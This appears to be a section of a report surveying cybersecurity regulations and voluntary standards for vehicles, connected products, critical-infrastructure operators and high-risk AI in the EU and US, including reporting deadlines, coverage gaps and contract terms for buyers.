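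**Vehicles.** UN Regulation 155 requires a car maker to obtain a certificate for its security management system, valid for at most three years, and then approval for each vehicle type. The EU has applied it to all new vehicles since July 2024. The regulation's list of threats includes attacks on back-end servers and Sybil attacks, but not training-data poisoning. The general duty to assess risks could still cover poisoning if an approval authority insisted on it.

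The United States doesn't apply Regulation 155. The Commerce Department's January 2025 rule instead restricts connectivity hardware, connectivity software and automated-driving software from companies linked to China or Russia. The software restrictions start with model year 2027 and the hardware restrictions with model year 2030. Makers and importers must file declarations of conformity. The rule concerns who supplied the technology, so a car with badly flawed American software can comply.

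**Connected products in the EU.** The Cyber Resilience Act (European Union, 2024) covers home batteries, solar inverters, phones and many industrial controllers, along with cloud functions that the maker designed and the product needs. It excludes medical devices and vehicles covered by EU type-approval rules. Makers must generally provide security updates for at least five years, or for the expected period of use if that is shorter. Most of the Act's duties apply from 11 December 2027 (McCann FitzGerald, *Cyber Resilience Act*).

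The reporting requirements already apply. A battery manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For a severe incident that doesn't involve such a flaw, the final report is due within a month of the notification. The manufacturer must also tell affected users.

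The European Union counts an incident as severe if it could lead to malicious code in the product. A maker may therefore have to report a break-in at the update server even if no battery has received a bad file. The reporting platform opened on the day the reporting duty began, but it had no interface for automated reports and no field for when the maker became aware of the incident, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA's Single Reporting Platform Was Still Not Live* (2026). Makers should keep their own record of that time, since all the early deadlines run from it.

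**Operators in the EU.** NIS2 applies to organisations that provide services, including energy, water, transport and health care. It also covers courier companies, so the delivery company would have to comply if it operated in the EU. NIS2 is a directive, so each country writes its own version into law, and operators have to check the national text. A battery maker could have to report the same attack under both NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act. The EU is still negotiating a package to simplify its data and cybersecurity rules, and agreement is expected in the first half of 2027, according to Freshfields.

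**High-risk AI in the EU.** The AI Act is the only one of the six that names data poisoning, altered models and inputs designed to cause errors among the attacks that providers must address. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, changed when these duties take effect. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products, according to the trade association Leaseurope. The National Law Review reports that the earlier date covers critical infrastructure only where the AI is a safety component. A solar forecast that only informs staff would probably not count as one.

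The AI Act's security duties do not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules. The July amendment moved machinery out of the full high-risk regime, and the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules. Most incident reports for medical devices will continue to fall under the EU's existing device rules.

A product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can also satisfy the AI Act's security requirements, but only if the maker's declaration shows that the product provides the level of protection the AI Act requires. A maker that has tested the product's passwords and updates but not its training data would have trouble showing this.

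### Voluntary standards

The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body, published more specific guidance on AI, CR515, in 2025. It covers security threats to machine-learning medical devices from data collection to maintenance. AAMI chose a short consensus report over a full standard because it wanted to publish quickly. By March 2026 the FDA had added CR515 to its list of recognised standards, according to AAMI (2026). Recognition lets a maker cite the document in its application but doesn't oblige anyone to use it.

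TS 104 223, a baseline for AI security from the European standards body ETSI, sets out 13 principles that run from a model's design to its disposal. NIST, the US standards agency, published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile in December 2025. The draft applies NIST's general security framework to protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. An earlier NIST profile, SP 800-218A, covers secure development of generative AI. These documents help an assessor decide what to ask, but following them does not by itself prove compliance with any of the six sets of rules.

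### What the rules and standards leave uncovered

CISA and ASD's ACSC note that international AI standards are written broadly for office and data-centre systems rather than operational technology. Data-centre staff can usually restart a server or withdraw a model within minutes, while a plant may have to keep running with equipment that reacts in milliseconds. The agencies add that AI may not meet the strict safety standards of such plants, and that auditors may struggle to trace its decisions. A utility therefore has to combine an AI standard with separate standards for industrial security and functional safety, and work out for itself how model drift affects the safety controller.

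Legal requirements also leave a gap for old equipment. The EU Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty covers products already on the market, but its design requirements generally don't, so a controller installed in 2015 can keep its default password without breaching them. NIS2, another EU law, may still require the operator to protect the controller.

None of the six sets of rules limits how quickly a fleet of home batteries may change its power, although such a limit could matter more to a grid than the security of any one battery. Some false data may also go unreported. For example, an owner who warms a battery's temperature sensor by hand does not exploit a software flaw, so the manufacturer may reasonably conclude that the Cyber Resilience Act does not require a report.

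Buyers can close some of these gaps by contract. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to ask suppliers for a list of software components, the location where any AI model runs and a way to switch AI features off. Suppliers should also agree to tell the plant if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice. A water utility could add its own terms, such as the right to hire penetration testers and a 24-hour deadline for reporting a break-in at the supplier.
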